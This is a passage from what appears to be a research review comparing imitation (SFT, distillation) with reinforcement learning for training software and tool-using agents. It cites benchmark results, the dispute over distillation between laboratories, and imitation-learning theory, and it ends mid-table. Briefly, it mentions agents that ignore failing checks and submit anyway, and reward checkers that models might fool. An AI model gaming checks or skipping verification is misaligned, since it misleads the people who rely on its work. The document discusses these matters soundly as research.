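Song and colleagues report the largest imbalance between the gains from SFT and RL. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 6.2% on SWE-bench Verified before SFT, 57.8% after SFT and 61.4% after RL, so SFT supplied about 93% of the total gain. The 6.2% was measured with different agent software, so this share is approximate, but no plausible correction would make RL's share larger than SFT's. With a 4-billion-parameter model, RL added somewhat more, raising the score from 27.6% to 33.4%. RL added 3.2 points to the score of Peng and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter agent, raising it from 64.3% after SFT to 67.5%.

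Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a more even division in *EnvFactory*, where they trained models to use software tools in conversation. They built 85 simulated environments in areas such as travel, finance and office work, and generated 1,622 conversations for SFT and 953 for RL. The table gives the results on multi-turn function calling, which tests whether a model calls the right functions over several turns, and the average over four tool-use benchmarks.

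| Model and measure | At the start | After SFT | After RL | SFT's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, function calling | 16.75% | 23.25% | 28.38% | 56% |
| Qwen3-4B, function calling | 33.50% | 44.25% | 48.50% | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B, function calling | 41.25% | 46.50% | 49.00% | 68% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, four benchmarks | 16.27% | 18.60% | 19.74% | 67% |
| Qwen3-4B, four benchmarks | 24.09% | 27.29% | 30.77% | 48% |
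| Qwen3-8B, four benchmarks | 29.23% | 30.82% | 33.40% | 38% |

By the same calculation, SFT supplied about 65% of the gain in OpenThoughts-Agent's 8B experiment. The share evidently depends heavily on the starting model and the benchmark. Song and colleagues' base model could barely act as a software agent, so it had a lot to learn from imitation. Qwen3-8B could already use tools fairly well, and RL supplied more than half of its average gain.

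Each method's share of the gain also depends on training order, because whichever method goes first gets credit for anything that either could have taught. Xu and colleagues ran RL on Qwen3-4B without SFT, and the model reached 41.38% on function calling. This improvement was more than half of the 15-point gain from both stages together. If SFT gets credit only for the part of the gain that RL alone did not achieve, its share drops from 72% to 47%.

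On some tasks, SFT and RL seem to help only when combined. On τ²-Bench, where agents deal with simulated airline, retail and telecom customers, Qwen3-4B scored about 25% before training and about the same after SFT alone or RL alone, but 30% after SFT followed by RL. It makes little sense to divide the credit for that gain between the two methods. Perhaps after SFT the model succeeded often enough to learn from RL. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) makes the related point that small or poorly prepared models often fail to benefit from RL.

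*EnvFactory* is not a clean test of outcome reward either, because its reward combines outcome with imitation. One part depends on whether the environment's database ends up in the right state, and the other on how closely the model's tool calls match a reference sequence that another agent produced. Xu and colleagues found that weighting the two parts equally worked best, and that rewarding the end state alone did worse. Their RL gain therefore shows that practice with a mixed reward helps.

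The effect of RL is easier to see in Song and colleagues' agent. SFT lowered its average from about 115 turns per task to about 94, and RL raised it to about 111. After RL, the agent ran more commands and edited files more often, and many of its attempts lasted until turn 120 or later, near the limit of 150. Song and colleagues read the change as more testing and repeated debugging. If they are right, this is the sort of habit that supporters of outcome reward have in mind, since the agent worked longer than it had after imitating its teachers and solved more problems.

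RL's advantage nearly disappeared, however, when the agents could try several times. Song and colleagues had each agent make eight attempts per problem and used a separate model to predict which patch would pass. The SFT agent then solved 70.2% of the problems and the RL agent 70.8%. This is the opposite of what Zhai and colleagues found, and it suggests that RL mostly made the agent more reliable. The selecting model may hide some of the difference because it makes mistakes. With a perfect choice among its eight attempts, the RL agent would have solved 76.2%. The selecting model was also trained on real test results, so the SFT agent's score partly depended on information about outcomes.

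Supporters of imitation can again reply that more recordings would have achieved what RL did. Song and colleagues report a plateau that seems to rule this out, but their sample count may include repeats. The benefit of further SFT data leveled off after about 48,000 of 60,000 samples, yet they list only about 12,600 recordings after filtering and trained for five passes, which comes to roughly 63,000. If the samples do include repeats, the plateau is weak evidence about the value of new recordings.

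### Separating reward from practice

The gains from RL in these systems may come partly from practice in situations the student's own actions lead to, and not only from the reward. Peng and colleagues came closer to separating the two by training Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a stronger model that already solved 61.4% of SWE-bench Verified, with on-policy distillation from the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. They used no test results in the training signal.

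The best version of this reached 66.1%, a gain of 4.7 points from practice with a teacher's guidance. When Peng and colleagues added outcome reward, based on test results, to the teacher's scores, the student gained another 3.2 points and reached 69.3%. Outcome reward without the teacher did about as well as the combination, provided that training used a more compute-intensive way of collecting attempts. For each task, the system generated up to 16 attempts and tried to assemble a group of eight with three to five successes, so that GRPO could compare successes with failures.

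This is better evidence for the value of reward than a plain comparison of SFT with RL, but it comes from one model on one benchmark, and each score averages three test runs rather than three training runs. It also does not show that the teacher's signal had reached its limit, since a stronger teacher might have supplied the missing 3.2 points.

Peng and colleagues themselves criticize outcome reward for missing careless habits. An agent that ignores a failing check, submits anyway and happens to pass gets the same reward as one that reproduces the bug and confirms the fix. They therefore had a language model grade how well each attempt tested its own work, and used the grade as an additional reward. The agent then reached 69.7%, hardly different from 69.3%. Outcome reward teaches an agent to avoid habits that often lead to failure, but a careless habit that usually does no harm can persist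 through training.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

The SFT loss is lowest when the student gives each action the same probability as the teacher would, so a perfect student of unselected recordings would only match its teacher. Selecting recordings can make the student better than its teacher. If a teacher solves a problem in 3 of 12 attempts and developers keep only those 3, the student copies a version of the teacher that always succeeds on that problem. Recordings from several teachers can also combine strengths that no single teacher has. A student can therefore beat its teacher's average score, but it has to copy very well for these gains to outweigh its copying errors.

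RL does not tie the student to its teacher this way, because the reward does not depend on what the teacher would have done. Peng and colleagues' browser agent is the clearest example among these systems. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 400 recordings of a 235-billion-parameter teacher, then ran RL on about 2,200 web tasks. The small model averaged a 68.4% success rate across three browsing benchmarks and substantially outperformed its teacher. They take this as a sign that RL can make a student better than its teacher.

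The result shows that a student can outperform its teacher, but perhaps not that this is easy. The student specialized in one kind of work, and a specialist can beat a much larger model that was not trained specifically for that work. Software agents have had less success. RL after imitation narrowed the gap for Song and colleagues' agent, but it still scored 61.4%, while newer versions of its two teachers scored 66.2% and 68.4% with the same agent software.

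Passing the teacher matters most at the frontier, where, as Shen and colleagues concede, there is no stronger model to copy.

### Imitating a learner

In March 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a broader argument about the ability to keep acquiring skills, rather than any particular skill. His examples of real learners are the 2013 program that taught itself to play Atari games, the board-game program AlphaZero and the human brain. Each chooses its actions and permanently changes itself in response to what happens. Each gets better the longer it runs and can find strategies that nobody showed it.

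Byrnes imagines training a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict every move the Atari program makes as it learns the game Breakout. Over a million steps, the program goes from random play to skilled play. The developers then freeze the transformer's weights and have it play, always making the move it predicts the program would make next. Byrnes says the transformer would not go on improving over another ten million moves to play far better than anything in its training data.

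The Atari program improved because a learning rule repeatedly changed its weights. The frozen transformer's weights cannot change, so it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes in its activations, the temporary values it computes while processing its input. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculations can build on one another each time it produces a token. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every program and would find the Atari program's learning rule among them, but training a transformer only finds the closest match among the things a transformer can compute. Byrnes thinks a model can imitate a person as they are today, or the same person after a month of studying new mathematics, but not the process that leads from one to the other.

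The strongest reply is that a language model can do all this over many passes. It can write down a conclusion and read it back, which feeds the result of its last layer into its first. Over a long attempt, this lets far more steps build on one another than the layers alone would allow. A model could keep notes on what it had learned, such as where to look first for a certain kind of bug, and RL could train it to write notes that help with later work.

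Byrnes answers that notes help only a reader who can understand them. He imagines developers removing all linear algebra from a model's training data and then giving the model a shelf of textbooks on the subject. Almost every sentence would depend on ideas, such as the matrix, that the model's weights do not contain. He predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books, and that its own notes would be as hard for it to understand as the textbooks. A critic responded that the model might work out explanations that suit it, one concept at a time, and try another explanation when one failed, but neither of them has run the experiment.

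Another objection is that the argument shows a limit of transformers, not of imitation. A recurrent network updates a memory at each step and could in principle store what it learns there. Byrnes accepts this but doubts that training would ever find such a solution at a useful scale. One critic found such a solution at a very small scale by training a recurrent network to imitate a standard algorithm for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The network trained on 50-step records but kept learning successfully up to step 100. Imitation can therefore pass on a learning rule if the rule is simple enough, though this test was far shorter than ten million moves of Breakout.

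Larger experiments of this kind are hard to interpret because a student that improves faster than its teacher may have learned how to learn, or may have memorized the strategy that the teacher eventually found. To tell which, Byrnes suggests cutting off the recordings while the teacher is still improving and seeing whether the student keeps improving past that point. In the published example that he and a critic discussed in most detail, the critic first thought the student had done so, then agreed that the graph did not show it.

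Even if Byrnes is right, his argument supports outcome reward less than it seems to. He also applies it to models trained by RL, because developers normally freeze those before release too. RL's advantage is that it can keep updating the weights from new attempts for as long as training runs. SFT can do the same if developers repeatedly train a model on its own best work, though they would need a way to decide which work is best. Byrnes accepts that such a loop would be real learning, but he doubts that it would give a language model new concepts.

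Byrnes's argument also has little bearing on tasks that take a few hours. He thinks a model that has read a great deal of code can do a day's programming by recombining what it already knows, without learning anything new in his sense. The limit he describes would matter for projects where a person works for months or years and comes to understand something that wasn't in any of the books they started with.

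## The case that imitation passes on skills reinforcement learning produced

OpenThinkerAgent and SWE-Lego learned to repair software without RL, but the models they copied had been trained with a great deal of it. A third view of imitation holds that it works mainly because of this earlier RL. On this view, the teacher learned through RL how to complete long tasks, and SFT on its recordings copies that skill into the student at a fraction of the cost. RL is still necessary, but the teacher's developer runs it instead of the student's.

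People who hold this view expect SFT on good recordings to work well, as supporters of imitation do. Unlike those supporters, they think there would be little worth copying if nobody had ever run RL on agents.

### Where the recordings come from

Raoof and colleagues made their final dataset with GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Its model card, *GLM-4.7*, lists the report on the older GLM-4.5 as its technical report, so the two models were probably trained in much the same way. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes RL on web searches and on software tasks that come with tests, and reports that this training also improved performance on other tasks, such as the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench.

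Z.ai also used imitation between rounds of RL, because RL on agent tasks takes a long time. Its researchers ran RL until progress slowed, then replaced the original SFT data with responses from the RL-trained model. SFT on these responses gave them a better starting model, because it learned by imitation the methods that the earlier model had found through RL. They then trained this model with RL again on harder tasks.

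Tao and colleagues recorded trajectories from Qwen3-Coder-480B. Alibaba's Qwen team reports, in an announcement quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, that it trained Qwen3-Coder by RL on long tasks that involve tools, using a system that can run 20,000 environments in parallel. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA used recordings of the same teacher to train. Models from two apparently independent projects can therefore learn skills that the same RL run produced.

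Outcome rewards can also influence a teacher before the stage its developer labels RL. GLM-5, another teacher that Raoof and colleagues tried, went through SFT and then separate RL stages for reasoning, agent tasks and general use. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the model's developers had already used RL-trained experts and rejection sampling to improve the SFT data.

Recordings of closed models are harder to trace to reinforcement learning. *TRACER* (2026) presents a system that finds suitable tools for agents, with training examples taken from transcripts on the public leaderboard of τ²-Bench. Of 636 turns from the retail tasks, 284 came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and smaller numbers came from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish less about their training than Z.ai does. They almost certainly used outcome reward to train these models as agents,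 but outsiders cannot tell how much that reward contributed to any recorded behavior.

### Training specialists and merging them

Developers increasingly use RL to teach skills and imitation to combine them in one model. RL on one kind of task tends to weaken skills that a model learned earlier, so many developers train several copies of a model, each by RL in a single domain, and then distill these specialists into one student. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models made this way. Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten specialists. The specialists are usually the same size as the student, so the student benefits from their extra training, not a bigger network. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters, each with its own SFT and large-scale RL. The developers could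 not fit them all on their accelerators, so they swapped them in one at a time.

The most common way to merge specialists is multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), a name from *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). For each task, the specialist in that domain serves as the teacher. The report's formula also lets developers add outcome reward to the teacher's signal.

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, compared this method with the alternatives. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter base model on broad data, then trained three copies by RL, one on mathematics, one on following precise instructions and one on software repair. They then tried several ways of putting all three skills into the original fine-tuned model. The table gives one benchmark for each skill; AIME is a mathematics competition, and IFBench tests instruction following.

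| Model | SWE-bench Verified | AIME 2026 | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before merging | 35.8% | 54.5% | 42.7% |
| RL specialist in that domain | 51.2% | 63.7% | 78.4% |
| One RL run on all three domains | 48.8% | 63.8% | 75.0% |
| SFT on the specialists' recordings | 45.8% | 63.4% | 81.0% |
| On-policy distillation | 50.4% | 65.3% | 77.9% |

RL added 15.4 points on software repair. SFT on the specialist's recordings passed on 10 of those points (about 65%), and on-policy distillation passed on 14.6 (about 95%). Ma and colleagues ran each software task only once, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

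They then trained new RL specialists in mathematics and instruction following, starting from the merged model, and merged again. Both skills improved on average, though mathematics only slightly. Software repair, which got neither new RL nor new distillation, stayed at about 50%. This fits the third view, since each gain began with RL, but they did not try a second round of distillation without new RL.

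On-policy distillation from another model proved harder, and a developer cannot assume it will work just because the teacher is stronger. When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B, a much larger and stronger model, the student's AIME 2026 score fell to 51.6%, below where it had started. With a different version of the training loss, it fell to under 1%. They attribute the failure to the student's token probabilities, which differed far more from Qwen3-235B's than from the specialist's. Peng and colleagues, however, gained 4.7 points on software repair from a much larger teacher.

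SFT may also be a better way to merge specialists than Ma and colleagues' result suggests. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, ran a similar comparison on four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave SFT more favorable conditions by keeping only the specialists' successful recordings and tuning the learning rate for SFT separately. SFT then passed on about 95% to 99% of what RL had added in the specialists' own domains, roughly as much as on-policy distillation did. For the largest model, on-policy distillation took about 15 to 23 times as many GPU-hours of training as SFT, not counting the compute used to generate the recordings. Xie and colleagues point out that the developers of MAI-Thinking-1 and Step 3.5 Flash already merge their specialists by SFT.

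This is the most direct evidence for the third view. Each specialist started from the same weights as the student, so the gain that SFT copied came from RL.

It is unclear why SFT did so much worse on software repair in Ma and colleagues' experiment. The tasks may be the reason, since Xie and colleagues' agents did simulated household chores, online shopping and database queries, which probably demand less than repairing a codebase. SFT may also have been poorly tuned. When Xie and colleagues reran a different group's earlier comparison, using better settings and only successful recordings, the SFT student's score rose from 23.8 to 32.1, against 32.6 for on-policy distillation.

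A student can nearly match its teacher on the tasks it trained on and still miss part of what RL taught the teacher. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) pretrained a very small model on arithmetic problems that take 2 to 10 operations. They made a teacher by running RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, then distilled the teacher into a fresh copy of the small model. The student gained 93% to 96% as much as the teacher on problems of that length, but only 76% to 86% as much on problems with 15 to 17 operations. SFT can also lower scores outside the specialists' domains, where Xie and colleagues' SFT students lost an average of 3.6 points, against 2.5 for on-policy distillation.

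Imitation can also pass on a skill that came from earlier imitation, as it did in Nemotron-Cascade 2. Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA ran a series of RL stages, each on a different kind of task, with a round of on-policy distillation in the middle. They had found that some RL shortened the model's reasoning and could hurt its mathematics, so they protected that skill by using their own SFT model, saved before any RL, as the mathematics teacher. In a test on mathematics alone, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 training steps, while GRPO reached 91.0% after 25.

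The model's software skill also seems to have come mostly from recordings. In a preliminary experiment, SFT alone reached 49.9% on SWE-bench Verified, and the finished model scored 50.2% after every RL stage, including one on software. These were separate training runs, so the difference does not measure what RL added, but the scores suggest that NVIDIA needed little RL of its own to reach that level. But its recordings and solutions came from Qwen3-Coder, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose developers all rely heavily on RL.

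### The dispute over copying between laboratories

American and Chinese developers have turned the same question into a political dispute. On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Among the targets |
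|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, computer use |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers for RL |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of these laboratories depends in significant part on skills extracted from American models.

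Some of the exchanges in the total served RL, so it is not a count of the recordings that students copied. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and Anthropic says that copiers may also use a model to write the tens of thousands of tasks that RL needs. Anthropic also does not name the models that the exchanges helped to train. MiniMax-M2 was one of the two teachers for Song and colleagues' open software agent, so some of that agent's skill may come indirectly from Claude, but the published figures cannot confirm it.

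Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, replied the same month in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3's whole SFT dataset had 20 billion. Lambert thought the Moonshot and MiniMax data could meaningfully improve a model, but he considered DeepSeek's share negligible and did not think distillation was crucial to any of the three laboratories.

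In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) presents the findings, which describe distillation as having spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In one early project, university researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. In a more recent project, researchers had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several programming agents and used them to train a smaller model. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model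 design. The documents establish that distillation is common, but not how much it adds to a model's ability.

In August 2026, Lambert argued in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that another model's outputs help most early in training, during midtraining and SFT, when they give a model its first reasoning patterns. A developer then has to generate and filter more data and run extensive RL. He thinks that distillation mattered more before laboratories scaled up RL, and that its contribution to final performance is still shrinking. He also doubts that access to the best model is decisive, because the strongest models are often ill-suited as teachers, as Raoof and colleagues found with GPT-5.3-Codex.

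Beren Millidge (2026), of the AI company Zyphra, had gone further in June. He holds that distilled data gives RL a starting point, but that the large gains come from RL on a model's own attempts. He expects that Chinese laboratories would hardly slow down if they lost access to Claude and GPT. They could pay human experts for demonstrations, or repeatedly fine-tune their own model on attempts chosen by rejection sampling. The second route would use more computing, but Millidge thinks finding the first successes is rarely the main difficulty. Laboratories struggle more to build varied environments and checkers that a model cannot fool, and a teacher's recordings do not solve those problems.

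All of them have a stake in the answer. Anthropic sells access to Claude and supports limits on chip exports to China, which it says distillation undermines. Zyphra trains on other models' outputs, and Olmo 3 was trained that way too. None of them compares a frontier model trained with a rival's outputs to the same model trained without them, which would settle the matter.

On both accounts, some laboratory has to run RL, but they differ on how much of it an imitator can skip. If Anthropic is right, a developer can skip much of its own RL by imitating a rival's RL-trained agent. If Lambert and Millidge are right, even recordings of an excellent RL-trained agent only prepare a student model for RL, and anyone who wants a frontier agent must still run RL at scale.

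Results from open agents fit Anthropic's account better. SFT supplied most of the gain in Song and colleagues' software agent, and Nemotron-Cascade 2 was hardly better at software repair after RL than the model from the earlier SFT experiment. But these students started far behind their teachers and had a lot to copy, and their developers ran RL on a small scale by frontier standards. Lambert and Millidge describe laboratories whose models are already close to the best available teachers. Both accounts could be right if imitation helps a developer most while it is catching up and RL helps most once it has nearly caught up.

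### Whether the ancestry proves anything

The fact that a dataset came from an RL-trained teacher does not show that the skills in it required RL. By 2026 nearly every strong agent had gone through RL, so nearly any dataset recorded from a strong agent had an RL-trained teacher. That would be true whether RL had contributed almost everything to the teachers' skill or only a little. To tell which, researchers would need two equally capable teachers, one trained with outcome reward and one without.

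In a related experiment, *Train4Merge* (2026) trained teachers from one shared starting model, some by SFT and some by RL, and passed their skills to students by on-policy distillation. In agent tasks, reasoning and perception, the RL teachers produced stronger students and passed on a larger share of their own gains. The proposed explanation is that RL had changed the weights less than SFT had, so the RL teachers stayed closer to the students. If that is right, the result does not support the third view, because it shows that RL made the teachers easier to copy, not that it gave them skills imitation could not have supplied.

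Models that learned to reason without copying anyone also leave open whether imitation can produce long-task skill without RL. Millidge points out that DeepSeek's original work on R1 included a reasoning model trained directly from a pretrained base with RL alone. It worked, although less efficiently and with some odd behavior. Microsoft later deliberately developed reasoning from scratch in its own model. These cases show that RL can produce reasoning without a teacher, but neither company was testing reward-free imitation, for which people are the obvious demonstrators.

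The origin of a skill may not matter to a developer with a practical task. Even if only RL could have discovered a good routine for reproducing a bug and testing the fix, thousands of public recordings now contain that routine, and a student model can learn it from them with no further RL. The third view is a reason for pessimism only about skills that no existing agent has.

A strict test of reward-free imitation also needs a student that has not learned from RL-trained models before the experiment begins. This is now hard to guarantee, because researchers publish agent recordings by the hundred thousand and leaderboards post full transcripts, which is where *TRACER* got its examples. A company that collects web text for pretraining may pick up any of these. Developers also add such material on purpose. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) built 200 billion tokens of trajectories as training data, including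 70 billion of code execution and 60 billion of long research tasks. Singhal and colleagues' midtraining data also included some agent trajectories.

Filtering can remove transcripts with a label or a recognizable format, but it is much less likely to catch a patch, a bug report or a forum answer that a model wrote and a person posted under their own name. For this reason, Millidge doubts that Microsoft removed every reasoning trace from its data. A model's behavior is also an unreliable sign of whether it trained on another model's output. Lambert explains that some Chinese models call themselves Claude because they trained on text that repeats Claude's habits of wording. But if a developer deleted every mention of Claude, a model trained on the remaining text would copy Claude's way of working without using its name.

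Contamination does little harm to a comparison of two training methods on the same base model, because both students start with the same exposure. It matters more for a claim that reward-free imitation has succeeded. If a student became a strong agent after training only on recordings of people, a skeptic could reply that its base model had already read thousands of transcripts from RL-trained agents. A failure would be easier to interpret, since any contamination should have helped the student. A developer could address the skeptic's objection by pretraining only on text from before language models worked as agents, but the student would then know nothing of recent software, and a poor result might be due to that gap rather than the training method.

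## Whether an imitator's errors compound over long tasks

Recordings contain only situations that the teacher reached. In the requests repair, the search listed two copies of `sessions.py`, and the teacher opened the one outside the build folder. Suppose a student trained on such recordings opens the other copy. It edits line 428, runs its test script and gets the same error, because Python loads the copy it didn't edit. The teacher never made this mistake in the recordings, so the student's history is now unlike those it trained on, and its next action is more likely to be wrong too. That action then becomes part of the history the student reads at the following turn.

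Covariate shift can turn an imitator's first mistake into many, and a longer task gives that first mistake more chances to occur. If such compounding errors explain much of RL's advantage over imitation, developers could get much of that advantage by letting the agent practice, without rewarding outcomes.

### The classical bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that an imitator's extra cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Their bound is

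$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here J is the expected total cost of an attempt of T steps, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The teacher is π* and the student is π̂. The student's error rate ε is how often its action differs from the teacher's, averaged over the situations the teacher reaches.

Over T = 100 steps, with an average error rate of ε = 0.001 in the teacher's situations, the student's extra cost can be as high as 10. If each mistake affected only one step, it would be Tε, or 0.1. The worst case is a student that goes wrong on the first step 10% of the time and makes no other mistakes in the teacher's situations, which averages to 0.1% over 100 steps. If that first mistake spoils all 100 steps, the expected cost is 10% of 100, or 10. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*,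 also cite a sequence-prediction problem whose formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes for the same T and ε.

On agent benchmarks, a failed attempt counts as one failure however many steps the agent wasted, so the worst-case drop in success rate grows in proportion to the task's length rather than its square. A 0.1% error rate per step can lower the success rate by at most 10 percentage points over 100 steps, but over 1,000 steps it could make the agent fail every task. How close a real agent comes to this worst case depends largely on whether it can undo its mistakes.

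### Correcting the student in its own situations

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Record the teacher doing the tasks and train a student on the recordings.
2. Let the student act, with the teacher taking some of the turns if the student is still weak.
3. In every situation that comes up, ask the teacher what it would do, and store the answer as a training target.
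4. Retrain the student on everything collected so far, and go back to step 2.

In the example above, the teacher would read the history of the wrong edit and the failed test, and might supply a command that checks which file Python loaded. The student would then have a target for a situation that the teacher would never have reached alone. After enough rounds, DAgger produces a student whose cost satisfies

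$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon + O(1)$$

The error rate ε now refers to situations that come up during training, more and more of which result from the student's own actions, and O(1) is a constant that does not grow with T. The new quantity u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately. If the teacher always needs five steps to repair the damage, u is 5 and the extra cost in the example is at most 0.5 plus the constant. If a single wrong action can spoil everything after it, u is as large as T and the bound returns to 10. The guarantee of linear growth therefore depends on recoverability, meaning that a competent agent can get back on track within a few steps.

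An agent repairing software can undo most of its mistakes, for example by closing a file it didn't need or reverting an edit. But it can't withdraw a bad patch after submitting it, or recover deleted work that has no other copy. It also has a limited number of turns, and mistakes use them up.

On-policy distillation also trains the student in situations the student itself reaches, but the teacher scores the student's tokens instead of supplying better actions. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a form of reinforcement learning in which the teacher replaces the outcome checker.

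On-policy distillation and SFT also penalize different faults. Suppose the teacher fixes the requests bug by decoding the byte string half the time and by calling the library's conversion function the other half, while a small student decodes the string 99% of the time. SFT minimizes forward KL divergence, a measure of mismatch, which is 1.61 here. On-policy distillation usually minimizes reverse KL divergence, which is 0.64. Reverse KL penalizes a student less for learning only one of two good methods, which may suit a student too small to learn both.

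Li and colleagues point out that on-policy distillation needs the teacher's token probabilities, which developers of closed models such as GPT and Gemini do not provide. They add that it works badly with a weak student, because the student makes mistakes early and the teacher then scores attempts that can no longer succeed. Their DAgger-style method needs only the teacher's next action, and the teacher takes many of the early turns.

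### When behavior cloning avoids the problem

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) overturned the common view that behavior cloning must suffer on long tasks by proving that, under certain conditions, its errors need not grow with task length. The proof depends on the log loss, which SFT already uses. Summed over a recording, this loss equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the student would take the whole recorded sequence of actions. Minimizing it therefore selects the student that makes the complete recordings most probable, and standard statistical theory limits how far that student's complete attempts can differ from the teacher's. If their attempts are nearly alike, the student and teacher succeed at nearly the same rate.

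For a teacher that always takes the same action in the same situation, the student's expected reward falls short of the teacher's by at most a constant times

$$R\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here n is the number of recordings, R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of different policies the student could learn, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The task length T does not appear in the bound. If the teacher's choices are partly random, the shortfall shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, but the bound still does not include T.

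The two results are compatible because Ross and Bagnell hold the error rate per step fixed as the task gets longer, while Foster and colleagues hold the number of recordings fixed. A thousand recordings of 200 steps contain twice as many of the teacher's choices as a thousand recordings of 100 steps, so the student should make about half as many errors per step and about the same number over the whole task.

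Language agents satisfy some of the conditions. When the reward is pass or fail, a pass earns the same amount however long the task is, so R does not grow with T. A language model also uses the same parameters at every step. Separate parameters for each step would make log|Π| grow with T and bring back the dependence on length.

The guarantee requires that some setting of the student's parameters reproduces the teacher's behavior, which is doubtful. An 8-billion-parameter student of GLM-4.7 almost certainly has no such setting. A student of any size has the same problem if a developer withheld the reasoning behind the recorded commands, because the actions then depend on text the student cannot see. The guarantee also covers only tasks like those in the recordings, and agents regularly face other kinds of tasks.

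*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines cloning when the student cannot reproduce the teacher. Cloning may then miss the best available student and find one whose mismatch with the teacher grows with the length of the task. If the best student has a mismatch of 0.001 on the paper's scale, cloning over 100 steps can produce one with a mismatch of around 0.1. The paper also proves that every method that adds up a separate loss for each step, including on-policy methods, has a worst case of this kind. DAgger is therefore not guaranteed in general to prevent this when a student is too small for its teacher. But a large mismatch need not mean failure, because a student can solve a task without reproducing its teacher's behavior.

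A teacher that makes mistakes causes a different problem. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) considered a teacher that is excellent except that a fraction of its actions are noise, and asked how many recordings a student needs to match the noise-free version. If 5% of actions are noise, only about 0.6% of 100-step recordings contain no noise, and the number of recordings required grows by a factor of about 1/0.95¹⁰², or 187. At 1% noise the factor is only 2.8, but at either rate it grows exponentially with the length of the task. If the student can instead ask the same noisy teacher what to do in the situations the student itself reaches, the requirement grows no faster than the square of the length.

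Their experiments suggest that the noise has to be heavy before this matters much. On grade-school mathematics problems, an on-policy method clearly beat cloning when the teacher sampled at temperature 4, which makes its words extremely erratic, but the two were close at the ordinary temperature of 1. Teachers with occasional bad habits fall somewhere in between. Noise may also help explain why laboratories often merge specialists by on-policy distillation even though the student is the same size as its teachers. Xie and colleagues nearly eliminated the gap by tuning SFT properly and keeping only successful recordings, which is one way to remove noise.

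### Drift and correction in software agents

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, studied how far imitators drift from their teacher during a task. The teacher was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the students were two models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on its recorded attempts. Each model attempted ten software repairs 50 times each. The researchers converted the history at every turn into a list of 4,096 numbers representing its content, then measured the distance between the students' histories and the teacher's. The distance fell slightly until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30 and kept rising after that. Random subsets of the teacher's own attempts stayed close to one another throughout.

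The drift is real, but the measurement does not show that errors compound. Each history includes every earlier step of the attempt, so one early difference in style remains in all later histories. A student that reached the fix by a different correct route would also appear to drift.

The better evidence comes from an experiment in correcting the drift. Lauffer and colleagues had a student begin each task, then handed control to the teacher at a random point within roughly the first 30 turns. In one attempt, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug, then the teacher located it, wrote a patch and tested it. They kept the attempts that passed the tests and trained the student only on the teacher's part of each. They call these recordings on-policy expert corrections. The table gives the results for the 32-billion-parameter student.

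| Further training | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 2,000 full teacher recordings | 34.4% |
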